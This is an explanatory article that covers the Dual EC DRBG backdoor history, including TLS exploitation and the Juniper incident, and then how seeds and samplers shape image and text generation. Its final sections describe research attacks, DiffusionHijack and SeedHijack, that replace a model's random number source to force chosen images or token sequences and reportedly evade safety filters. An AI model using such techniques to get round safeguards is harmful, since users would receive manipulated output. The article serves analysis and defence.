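In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. RSA disputed the report, though Green found it unclear what the company was denying. In a February 2014 speech, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, said the company had made Dual EC the default because its market for encryption tools was increasingly limited to the federal government and its suppliers, and the default let it meet government certification requirements.

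This explains why RSA would offer Dual EC but not why RSA would make it the default. Green pointed out that RSA could have satisfied a government customer by including the generator as an option. NIST's standard also contained three faster generators, and BSAFE already implemented some of them. RSA's chief technology officer, Sam Curry, had said in September 2013 that elliptic curves were in vogue when the company made the choice and that generators based on hash functions were under scrutiny. Green replied that the scrutiny had concerned a single obsolete design, which had since been fixed. Curry's reasons also don't explain why RSA kept Dual EC as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

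### The disclosures of 2013 and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year that aimed, among other things, to covertly influence the design of commercial products so that the NSA could exploit them. The New York Times did not name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 NIST standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered a fatal weakness in 2007, which fits Dual EC. It also reported that the NSA had written the standard, pushed it on an international group, and privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

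That month NIST issued a bulletin that strongly recommended against using Dual EC, and it reopened SP 800-90 for public comment. RSA advised its customers to stop using Dual EC, its own default generator. NIST published a draft revision of the standard without Dual EC on 21 April 2014, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. The final version followed in June 2015.

The mathematics proves that whoever generated the points could have kept a trapdoor. Kelsey's statements and the released emails show that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points and opposed choosing Q in a verifiable way. These facts don't establish that the NSA built Dual EC to have a backdoor. The most direct evidence for that claim is the leaked material as the newspapers described it. The circumstantial evidence is strong, but nobody has published the trapdoor value d.

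The NSA has come closest to a public apology in a letter by Michael Wertheimer, its director of research, to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Wertheimer called it "regrettable" that the agency had not dropped its support for Dual EC once researchers discovered that it could contain a trapdoor. He wrote that the agency had kept supporting it because of the cost to the Defense Department of deploying a new algorithm, and that this was not an adequate reason. Green objected that Wertheimer regretted only the continued support and still defended the decision to put Dual EC in the standard. Wertheimer also wrote that ANSI, NIST and the public had openly studied the concerns in 2007, but by then committee members had known of them for more than two years and RSA had been shipping the generator for three.

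### Whether the trapdoor worked on real connections

Someone who holds d still needs to see enough of the generator's output, and an eavesdropper sees only what a protocol sends unencrypted. In April 2014, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues published *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, in which they generated their own parameters and showed that the attack worked in real life. A month later, George said that he had challenged critics to do this and that nobody had.

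TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When a connection begins, the server sends the client a session ID of up to 32 bytes and a nonce with 28 random bytes, both unencrypted. In the connections that the researchers studied, the server also picks a secret number, which it uses to agree on an encryption key with the client. If Dual EC generates all three values, an eavesdropper who holds d can recover the generator's state from the session ID and nonce, compute the secret number and decrypt the connection. The eavesdropper does not need to interfere with the connection and can work from an old recording.

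The researchers tested the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel (the TLS software in Windows) and OpenSSL. Like Shumow and Ferguson, they replaced Q with a point for which they knew d. They then recorded and decrypted connections. The table gives the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Library | Attacker's starting point | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
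| BSAFE for C | Session ID and nonce | 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Nonce | 64 minutes |
| SChannel | Nonce from an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| SChannel | Session ID from a single connection | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired) | Session ID, with process number and counter known | 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired) | Session ID, with counter known and process number unknown | 83 minutes |

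The differences come mostly from details that the programmers probably did not connect with Dual EC. For example, a nonce with only 28 bytes of output leaves the attacker 32 bits to guess instead of 16, which means 65,536 times as many possibilities.

BSAFE for C saved unused bytes for later and always requested output in whole blocks, so the session ID and the nonce together always contained a full block, although the attacker had to try up to 30 positions to find it. The Java version made its session ID from part of the nonce and a fixed text that identified RSA's software, instead of drawing it from Dual EC. The session ID therefore gave the attacker no extra output, but it made vulnerable servers easy to recognise.

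SChannel generated its secret number before the nonce, so an attacker could not use the nonce to predict the secret number for the same connection. The attacker had to start from an earlier connection or from the session ID, part of which SChannel altered before sending it. But SChannel reused the same secret number for two hours, so recovering it once exposed every connection that relied on it. SChannel also computed the extra update that NIST had added in March 2007 but discarded the result, apparently because of a bug. The mistake did not protect users, because SChannel supplied no additional input.

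OpenSSL was the only one of the four that supplied additional input. Each request included the time in seconds and microseconds, a counter and the number the operating system had assigned to the running program. The attacker could read the seconds from the connection but had to guess the rest. Each unknown bit of the counter doubled the 83-minute attack time, so a server that had been running for a long time could take a lot of computation to attack. But an attacker who had succeeded once could follow the counter from then on.

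The OpenSSL attack was also largely hypothetical. A bug shut Dual EC down as soon as it started, and the researchers had to fix it before testing. OpenSSL had still passed government certification, because the bug did not appear in the library's test mode. Perhaps nobody had ever run this version of Dual EC, although a company could have fixed the bug privately. Counts of certified products therefore greatly overstate how many people were exposed.

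For the other libraries, the researchers estimated that the electricity for an attack would cost between 0.001 cents and one dollar. Anyone who held d could have afforded to repeat the attack on a large scale, especially against BSAFE for C. If the server signed its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common signature methods, breaking a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which the attacker could use to impersonate it.

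The researchers scanned the internet for servers that an attacker could recognise as targets, and found the Java library's identifying text on only 386 of about 8 million. That is a lower bound on the use of BSAFE, since administrators could switch the text off and the C version the researchers studied did not include it. They measured what someone who knew d could do, but found no direct evidence that anyone had done it.

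### Extended Random

In 2008, Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, a contractor, proposed an addition to TLS called Extended Random, which would have made these attacks much easier. The Department of Defense funded the work. Extended Random let the client and server exchange much longer random values in the open, up to 65,535 bytes each. This is harmless with a sound generator, but with Dual EC it gives an eavesdropper at least one full block and further output for checking guesses, which removes the extra factor of 65,536 and makes attacks on the larger curves feasible. According to the proposal, the Department of Defense wanted public random values to be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that comes close to exploiting the existing length. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) offers two possible explanations, that the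 NSA wrongly believed the change improved security or that it wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. Green writes that the NSA did not share its motives with Rescorla.

The organisation responsible for TLS never adopted the proposal, but Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in BSAFE for Java. RSA had switched it off in the version they studied, and they had no evidence that RSA had ever shipped it switched on. That evidence came later, when some Canon printers failed to connect with software that used TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol. David Benjamin, an engineer investigating the failures, bought one of the printers and traced the fault to BSAFE, which had Extended Random switched on under an identifying number that TLS 1.3 used for something else. RSA had therefore shipped the feature in consumer products, though this does not show why.

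### The Juniper case

Anyone who can change Q in a product can take over the trapdoor. On 17 December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Organisations, including parts of the US government, used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues examined dozens of versions of ScreenOS in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and gave a shorter account in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

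Juniper had added Dual EC to ScreenOS in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. As precautions, it used its own Q instead of the official one and passed Dual EC's output through a second, older generator so that no raw output would leave the device.

Neither precaution worked as Juniper later claimed. A different Q helps only if nobody knows the matching d, and Juniper never showed how it had generated its Q. The second generator never ran in the default configuration because of a programming error. The routine that produced random numbers tracked its progress with a counter, but it first called a subroutine that set the same counter to its final value. The main routine then acted as if it had finished, so the device used Dual EC's raw output. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this routine and read the code, but they didn't see it until Willem Pinckaers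 pointed it out.

The same release made two other changes that helped an attacker. It lengthened the nonces that the device sent at the start of a VPN connection from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes to recover the state of Dual EC, so the old length would have made the attack impractical, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from going beyond 20. ScreenOS also began to generate nonces in advance, usually before the secret keys for the same connection, so an eavesdropper could often decrypt a connection using only a recording of it. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The company did not explain them, even after a congressional hearing.

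Before Juniper released new versions of its software in August and September 2012, an unknown party got into the source code and replaced Q. The intruder also changed the expected output in the software's test of Dual EC, and needed to change little else. Whoever knew the d that matched the new Q could then decrypt VPN traffic. If anyone had held a trapdoor for Juniper's original Q, it stopped working on the updated devices.

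Juniper did not notice for three years. In October 2013, after NIST's warning about Dual EC, the company assured its customers that ScreenOS used Juniper's own points and passed the output through the second generator. ScreenOS was actually using the intruder's point, and the second generator was not running. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for government certification had also failed to notice that the second generator was inactive. Tests of the output could not have exposed the new Q.

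To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q for which they knew d. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic. In an older version of the protocol, however, the encryption keys also depend on a password that both sides share, so a strong password would have kept the attacker out.

Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' findings. In their 2018 account, the researchers could not say who had changed the code or whether anyone had ever known the d for Juniper's original Q.

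They consider the case a warning for governments that want companies to build in a way for the police to decrypt messages. The NSA's term for access that only it can use is "nobody but us". Most of the debate about such systems had concerned the risk of someone stealing the secret key. The intruder at Juniper did not need to steal one, because the software already had everything else the attack required and changing a constant was enough to transfer the access to someone new. Building the same capability into ordinary software would have required much larger changes, with a greater risk of discovery.

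### What NIST changed

NIST reviewed the standard's history, though not through a formal internal investigation, and asked an outside advisory committee, VCAT, to examine how it develops cryptographic standards. VCAT consulted seven experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Its *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) concluded that NIST had reconstructed the events in good faith and as thoroughly as its records and the available time allowed. The report also said the experts had identified "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that led to the inclusion of Dual EC.

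Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, said that the drafters learned of both the bias and the possible backdoor while they were still writing the standards, and that either problem should have kept Dual EC out in its existing form. According to Kelsey, NIST relied on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that it lacked, and the editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism. Dual EC had a champion on the committee, which also wanted existing products to comply with the new standard. Poor record-keeping made matters worse and later hampered attempts to find out what had gone wrong.

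VCAT advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve outside researchers more closely and develop standards through open competitions where appropriate. It did not ask NIST to stop working with the NSA. A 2002 law directs NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, as NIST noted when it announced the review. VCAT said NIST had to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and that NIST's management should seek changes to any requirement that hindered this.

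NIST's new rules address several of the failures in the Dual EC case. NIST now commits to listing every co-author of a standard, whereas SP 800-90A named its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements. It also promised to identify the NSA's contributions and to require public analysis of any algorithm the agency proposes. Under these rules, a reader in 2006 would have known who supplied P and Q. NIST also said it would publish and publicly answer every comment it receives, which would have made Gjøsteen's paper harder to ignore. It planned to keep addresses open for comments outside the official period and to keep better records of drafts and internal analyses. It has put online its memorandum of understanding with the NSA and a page, *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016), that links to released emails and committee notes.

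Kelsey doubted that new procedures would be enough to prevent another Dual EC. He put more weight on independent expertise, a different working culture at NIST and a changed relationship with the NSA. He said standards committees were used to members who tried to promote their own companies' patents, but had little experience with members who might be trying to weaken a standard.

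## What random numbers decide in image and text generation

A diffusion model can draw all its random numbers before it begins to form a picture. A language model draws them as it writes, often one for each word or fragment of a word. In both, the random numbers determine which of the many outputs possible for a prompt the model produces. How much they affect the output depends on the model, its settings and the prompt.

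### From the seed to the initial noise

Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, works on a compressed version of the picture called a latent, which a separate network called a decoder then expands into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind this design, compared several degrees of compression and found that shrinking each side of the image by a factor of 4 or 8 worked best. Stable Diffusion uses 8 and stores four numbers at each position, so the latent of a 512 by 512 image contains 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, compared with 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 for the pixels.

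Every image starts as a latent full of noise, which the software makes as follows:

1. It takes a seed from the user or, if the user gives none, picks one itself.
2. A generator stretches the seed into a long series of whole numbers.
3. The software converts the whole numbers into Gaussian numbers, for instance with the Box–Muller transform.
4. It arranges 16,384 of these numbers in the shape of the latent. This array is the initial noise.

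The user sees almost none of this. *A walk through latent space with Stable Diffusion*, a tutorial for the machine learning library Keras, uses one line of code to turn the seed 12345 into the whole array of random numbers.

The same seed gives the same noise only if the generator is also the same. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and Philox on graphics processors, according to Prabhu and colleagues. A user on the PyTorch forum reports in *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated* that the first three Gaussian numbers from seed 10 are −0.6014, −1.0122 and −0.3023 on an ordinary processor, but −0.1029, 1.6810 and −0.2708 on a graphics processor. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a popular library of diffusion models, recommends drawing the noise on the ordinary processor and then moving it to the graphics processor if reproducibility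 matters.

A 32-bit seed has 2³² possible values, so it can select only about 4.3 billion different arrays, a tiny share of those that could exist. The positive and negative signs of the 16,384 numbers can alone form 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ patterns, a number with 4,933 digits. Still, 4.3 billion is plenty for any user. At one image per second, trying every seed with a single prompt would take 136 years.

### Denoising and the parameter eta

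To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to real images and have a neural network learn to predict that noise. A noisy image at step t is the mixture

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions. Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from the initial noise x_T, where α is close to 0, and ends with a clean image, where α is 1.

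Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a widely used rule for getting from one step to the next, known as DDIM. The network first predicts the noise in xₜ, written ε̂. Subtracting this noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

The sampler then mixes a smaller amount of noise back in:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · z

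The first term is the estimated clean image and the second is noise that the network has just predicted. The last term is fresh Gaussian noise z, and σₜ sets its strength:

σₜ = η · √((1 − αₜ₋₁)/(1 − αₜ)) · √(1 − αₜ/αₜ₋₁)

The user chooses the parameter η (eta). At η = 0 the last term disappears, and at η = 1 the rule matches that of the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), an earlier and slower method.

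To illustrate the difference with a single number from the latent, let αₜ be 0.36, αₜ₋₁ be 0.64, the current value be 1, and the network's predicted noise be 0.5. The estimated clean value is (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1. With η = 0, the next value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 every time the step is repeated. With η = 1, it is about 0.969 + 0.496z, where z is freshly drawn each time, so z = 1 gives 1.465 and z = −1 gives 0.473.

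At η = 0 the image is therefore a fixed function of the initial noise and the prompt. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists four other things that must stay the same: the model's weights, the schedule of α values, the number of steps and the way the computer rounds its arithmetic.

When η is above 0, the initial noise alone no longer determines the image. Song and colleagues note that at η = 1 the same initial noise leads to very different pictures. A run of 50 steps uses 50 arrays of random numbers: the initial noise and a new array at every step except the last. These arrays normally all come from the same generator, so the seed still determines the result.

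Setting η to 0 gives good images in fewer steps. Song and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ten steps gave an FID of 13.36 at η = 0 and 41.07 at η = 1. With 1,000 steps, the scores were close, at 4.04 and 4.73.

Song and colleagues also found that, at η = 0, images from the same initial noise share most of their main features whether the sampler takes 20 steps or 1,000. They ran the rule in reverse to get from a picture to its noise, then recovered the picture from that noise with very little error. The initial noise therefore encodes the picture's content, and taking more steps only refines the picture.

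Many newer image generators, including the FLUX family, are flow models. At each step, the network predicts a direction from noise towards an image, and the sampler moves the latent a short way in that direction. Standard sampling adds no fresh noise, so here too the initial noise and the prompt determine the image.

### How much the prompt leaves to the noise

The prompt enters the network at every denoising step, through a component called cross-attention. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) explains that each patch of the noisy latent assigns a weight to every token of the prompt and takes in information from the tokens according to those weights. The weights depend on what the patch already contains. If the prompt is "A crocodile in a sweater", the initial noise can therefore influence where the crocodile appears, though the crocodile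 itself comes from the prompt.

Users can strengthen the prompt's influence with a setting called guidance, but the result still depends on the initial noise. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some initial noises match a prompt well even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it even under strong guidance.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) measured the effect of seeds using about 46 million images, made by running 22,512 prompts with each of 1,024 seeds on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the one-step SDXL Turbo. A classifier trained to identify which seed had produced an image was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for both models, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. This shows that each seed leaves a consistent trace across prompts, though not whether a person would notice it.

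In other tests in the study, some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures, a large area of sky, or a border around the image. The researchers also combined 40 objects with 22 variations in wording, such as "a pale bowl" and "a round bowl". For a given object, the seed largely determined its position, size and distance, and the wording made little difference. In a separate test, the researchers asked a model to remove an object from a photograph. With certain seeds, the model tended to fill the gap with unwanted lettering.

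Image quality also varied with the seed. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the seeds ranked in largely the same order on a second set of prompts. This range overstates what a user could gain by choosing seeds. When the researchers restricted sampling to 65 of the best seeds, the FID improved only from 19.33 to 19.05. Random seeds scored better than the best single seed, probably because FID also worsens when images lack variety, and images from one seed resemble each other.

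In the same study, the researchers changed the seed partway through denoising and saw no visible effect. They concluded that the initial noise matters far more than later noise. But they used the DDIM sampler, which adds no later noise when η is at its usual setting of 0. If they kept that setting, changing the seed could not have affected the image, so the test is weak evidence about samplers that do add later noise.

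Seeds also affect whether the picture shows what the user asked for. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) lists missing and misplaced objects among the typical results of a bad seed. To find seeds that tend to produce the right number of objects, *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) generated 30,000 images of two to six objects and used another AI model to count what each one showed. Even the best seeds could not make up for a model's weakness at counting. With them, one image generator drew the right number of objects 73.3 percent of the time when asked for two, but only 18.3 percent when asked for six.

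The noise makes less difference in some newer models, whose images for a given prompt are more alike. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* that FLUX.1-dev repeatedly produced almost the same picture for the prompt "a portrait photo of a woman".

Distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slower one in far fewer steps, can narrow the range further. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.242 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.158 for a distilled version. A correction to the first denoising step raised the distilled version's score to 0.234.

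*TwinFlow* (2025) compares two fast versions of Qwen-Image by how much their images differ when the noise changes. The Lightning version scored about 0.30 and the paper's own version about 0.50. Findings about how much seeds affect images in Stable Diffusion 2.0 therefore do not automatically apply to every current model.

### One draw, one token

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software picks one. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods for picking a token.

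The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, uses inverse transform sampling with the Mersenne Twister. It lays the probabilities end to end so that they fill the range from 0 to 1. Then it draws one uniform random number u and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose the text so far is "The weather is" and only three tokens can follow:

| Token | Probability | Segment |
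|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |

If u is 0.62, the next token is "cold". The model then computes new probabilities for what follows "The weather is cold", and the software draws another number.

Most software filters the tokens before it draws. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. In the example, top-p sampling with p = 0.75 keeps "sunny" and "cold", whose probabilities add to 0.8, and drops "wet". The software rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The segment for "sunny" now runs from 0 to 0.625, so the same draw of 0.62 gives "sunny" instead of "cold".

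An observer who knows u therefore also needs the model, the text so far and the filter settings to work out the probabilities and predict the next token. Only tokens with nonzero probability after filtering can be drawn.

Sometimes the random number has little or no effect on which token is chosen. After "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", the model is almost certain to continue with "Obama". If one token's probability alone exceeds the top-p threshold, llama.cpp picks that token without drawing a random number. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, uses no random numbers.

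The vLLM software, which many servers use to run language models, works differently. For each candidate token it draws a random number q from the exponential distribution, divides the token's probability by q, and picks the token with the highest result. It uses Philox as its generator. In the three-token example, draws of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give these values:

- sunny: 0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.42
- cold: 0.3/0.5 = 0.60
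- wet: 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22

The software picks "cold". Over many draws, both methods produce each token in proportion to its probability, so their text has the same statistics. But they turn a seed into tokens differently, so moving a model from llama.cpp to vLLM will usually change the text even if the user keeps the same seed.

Each token also affects all the later ones. If "cold" replaces "sunny", the rest of the answer may be about coats instead of sunglasses, even if the later random numbers stay the same.

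### When the same seed gives a different image

Besides random numbers, the output can depend on whether a server processes a request alone or in a batch with others, which saves time. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducible by Seed?* by generating each image alone and again in a batch, with the same prompt, seed and model. Repeating a run exactly gave the same image, down to the last bit, but nearly every image changed when they switched from a single image to a batch.

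The table shows their results for sets of 100 prompts, computed in a common 16-bit number format. The similarity score (SSIM) is 1 for identical images. Autoregressive models build an image one token at a time, as a language model builds a sentence.

| Model | Type | Mean similarity, alone and in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | Diffusion | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | Diffusion | 0.999 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.876 |
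| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Diffusion | 0.875 |
| Emu3.5 | Autoregressive | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, random sampling | Autoregressive | 0.400 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, greedy decoding | Autoregressive | 0.418 |

The likely cause is rounding. A computer that keeps four digits calculates 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 1,000 if it adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, so the totals differ slightly.

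These differences usually stay small in a diffusion model, which updates the whole latent at each step. In an autoregressive model, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and that changes the context for every later token. Conde and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. It fits the result for Janus-Pro-7B, whose output changed about as much under greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers, as under random sampling.

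Most of the changed images were as good as the originals. But in one case, Qwen-Image-2.1 drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone and garbled the digits when it generated the image in a batch. Coarser number formats often made the differences larger. HiDream-O1's output was unaffected at 16 bits, but its similarity fell to 0.686 in fp8, an 8-bit format.

The type of graphics processor also affects the image. When the researchers ran SDXL on two types with identical initial noise, none of the 302 pairs of images matched exactly, although the average similarity was 0.987.

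PyTorch offers deterministic versions of some operations, which are often slower, but these address a different problem. In the study, repeated runs already matched exactly, and the images changed only when the setup did. For language models, engineers have written software whose results do not depend on the batch. Conde and colleagues know of no comparable method tested for image generators. Reproducing an image exactly therefore requires knowing the batch size, number format and processor type, as well as the prompt, seed and sampling settings.

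### Where trust enters

A user who types a prompt relies on a chain of software and hardware to supply honest random numbers and use them properly.

| Place | What the user relies on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed source | The seed is the one the user chose, or one nobody else could guess | The software takes the seed from the clock or always uses the same one |
| Generator code | The code runs the algorithm it is supposed to run | An altered library returns other numbers |
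| Conversion | The numbers follow the distribution the model needs | A faulty formula makes the noise too weak or too strong |
| Framework | The numbers reach the model unchanged | The framework replaces them or ignores the user's seed |
| Hardware | Calculations come out the same each time | Another processor or batch size changes the rounding |

Prabhu and colleagues group an attacker's possible targets into the seed source, the libraries a framework depends on, and the framework itself. They were writing about training, but image and text generation often use the same components. They consider attacks on the framework the most powerful, because the attacker can also change how the model uses the random numbers. They also consider these attacks easier to notice than attacks on the seed or the libraries.

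None of these changes requires altering the model's weights, so someone who checks that a model file matches the official release learns nothing about the random numbers the model will receive.

The places also differ in how much freedom they give an attacker. An attacker who controls only a 32-bit seed has to choose from the 4.3 billion noise arrays that an honest generator could have produced. Controlling the generator, the conversion or the framework lets the attacker supply an array that no seed would produce. In text generation, the same control would let the attacker choose the draws, but the model would still set the probabilities at each step.

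## What a replaced generator has been shown to control

In May 2026, Ziyang You of Fujian University of Technology in China and two overlapping groups of colleagues released two demonstrations in which they replaced a generative model's source of random numbers and left its weights unchanged. DiffusionHijack (You and colleagues) targets image generators. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SeedHijack, an attack on language models. Both demonstrations assume an attacker who can already alter software on the victim's machine. The researchers report that the safety filters and alignment training they tested did not stop the attacks.

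The attacker's control varied widely. With images, it depended on whether the attacker knew the prompt in advance. With text, it depended on whether the attacker could read the model's probabilities as it ran.

### Images from a prompt the attacker expects

The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL. For each condition, the researchers ran ten prompts ten times each, with 50 denoising steps and a guidance setting of 7.5. One variant of the replaced source always supplied the same initial noise. The other always started from the same seed, which also fixed the noise that the sampler adds at later steps when η is above 0. The table shows the average similarity (SSIM) between images, where 1 means identical.

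| Model | η | Replaced source | Ordinary generator | Quantum numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.185 | 0.177 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.402 |

The last column is for a proposed defence, described below. Stable Diffusion XL scores higher even with an ordinary generator, which the researchers attribute to the more consistent structure of its images.

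The perfect scores are expected under the sampling rule, and any user who enters the same seed and prompt twice gets the same image for the same reason. A hundred trials therefore provide little more evidence than one, but they confirm that the image software accepted the replaced numbers and did not check whether the noise was fresh.

The attacker can choose which picture the model draws, but only from those it could draw for the expected prompt. This is because the researchers define the target image as the model's output for that prompt and the chosen noise. In one example, the prompt was "a photo of a cat sitting on a windowsill". Three runs with the replaced source of randomness gave the same cat, while three ordinary runs gave three different cats.

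The main experiment measured whether the runs matched each other, not how far an attacker could push a picture away from what the prompt describes. The paper's one measurement of that kind compares the prompt with the image using CLIP, a network that represents texts and pictures as comparable lists of numbers. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers call it a cosine distance and report averages of 2.2 and 2.6, but a cosine distance cannot exceed 2.

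The attacker also has to predict the exact prompt, which is plausible when a program sends the same prompt every time but much less so when a person types freely. An exact copy may require the same hardware too. The researchers ran everything on one type of graphics processor. An attacker who prepared a picture on another type would probably get a close copy, not an identical one, as Conde and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion XL.

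### Images from a prompt the attacker does not know

You et al. write in their summary that the attack operates independently of the user's prompt, and they list making the prompt irrelevant as one of the attacker's aims. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at η = 0, with 100 pairs of prompts at each of three guidance settings.

| Guidance | Similarity with fixed noise | Similarity with independent noise |
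|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.279 | 0.066 |
| 3.0 | 0.256 | 0.091 |
| 7.5 | 0.222 | 0.109 |

At a guidance of 7.5, fixing the noise doubled the similarity, and the researchers conclude that the attack "significantly biases generation" towards the attacker's content. Their own main experiment suggests a more modest reading. On the same model and at the same settings, two ordinary images of one prompt, made from unrelated noise, had an average similarity of 0.179. Putting the two experiments together gives four cases:

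| What the two images share | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Prompt and noise | 1.000 |
| Noise only | 0.222 |
| Prompt only | 0.179 |
| Neither | 0.109 |

Fixed noise clearly makes images from different prompts somewhat more alike, since 0.222 is well above 0.109. But images that share only their noise are barely more alike than two ordinary pictures of the same prompt, which don't look like copies of each other. Scores for those ordinary pairs averaged 0.179, with a standard deviation of 0.072. If they follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of the pairs score above 0.222. The researchers give no standard deviations for the tests with unknown prompts.

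The score is also a poor measure of content. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches at the same position in both images, here 11 by 11 pixels. A picture of a ship and a picture of a kitchen can score higher than two pictures of the same cat in different parts of the frame, if the ship and kitchen pictures are both dark on the left and bright on the right. The researchers did not measure whether the attacker's intended subject appeared in images from other prompts.

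*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the initial noise strongly influences colours, poses and composition whatever the prompt, but not necessarily the details of meaning. A lion and a cat generated from the same seed often have similar shapes and positions, but each image still shows the animal named in its prompt.

*All Seeds Are Not Equal* tested how the seed affects where objects appear in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers made 512 images using eight seeds, eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds, always asking for four objects. Each seed had its own areas where objects tended to appear. The seed also affected whether the images were correct, with 14 of 16 correct for one seed and only 3 for another. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, images from one seed sometimes had a thick dark border on the left, and images from another sometimes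 had a photo frame.

An attacker who cannot anticipate the prompt can therefore influence layout and colour, and perhaps how often the model makes mistakes, but the prompt largely determines the subject. Stronger guidance weakens this influence. In the hijacking experiment, the gap between fixed and independent noise shrank from 0.213 to 0.113 as guidance rose from 1.0 to 7.5. You et al. list the only moderate similarity as a limitation. They did not test newer models such as FLUX.1-dev, whose images for a given prompt can vary much less with the noise.

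### Forcing a language model's words

SeedHijack replaces the random number that picks each token in inverse transform sampling. An attacker who wants a particular token has to know which segment between 0 and 1 selects it, and this depends on the probabilities the model has just computed. SeedHijack's replacement source of random numbers had access to those probabilities at every step.

They began with GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They combined three top-p thresholds with three temperatures, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. For each of the nine combinations they ran 20 prompts with three seeds, for a total of 540 trials. In each trial they chose a sequence of tokens in advance and counted the trial as a success only if the model produced all of them, which it did in 538 trials.

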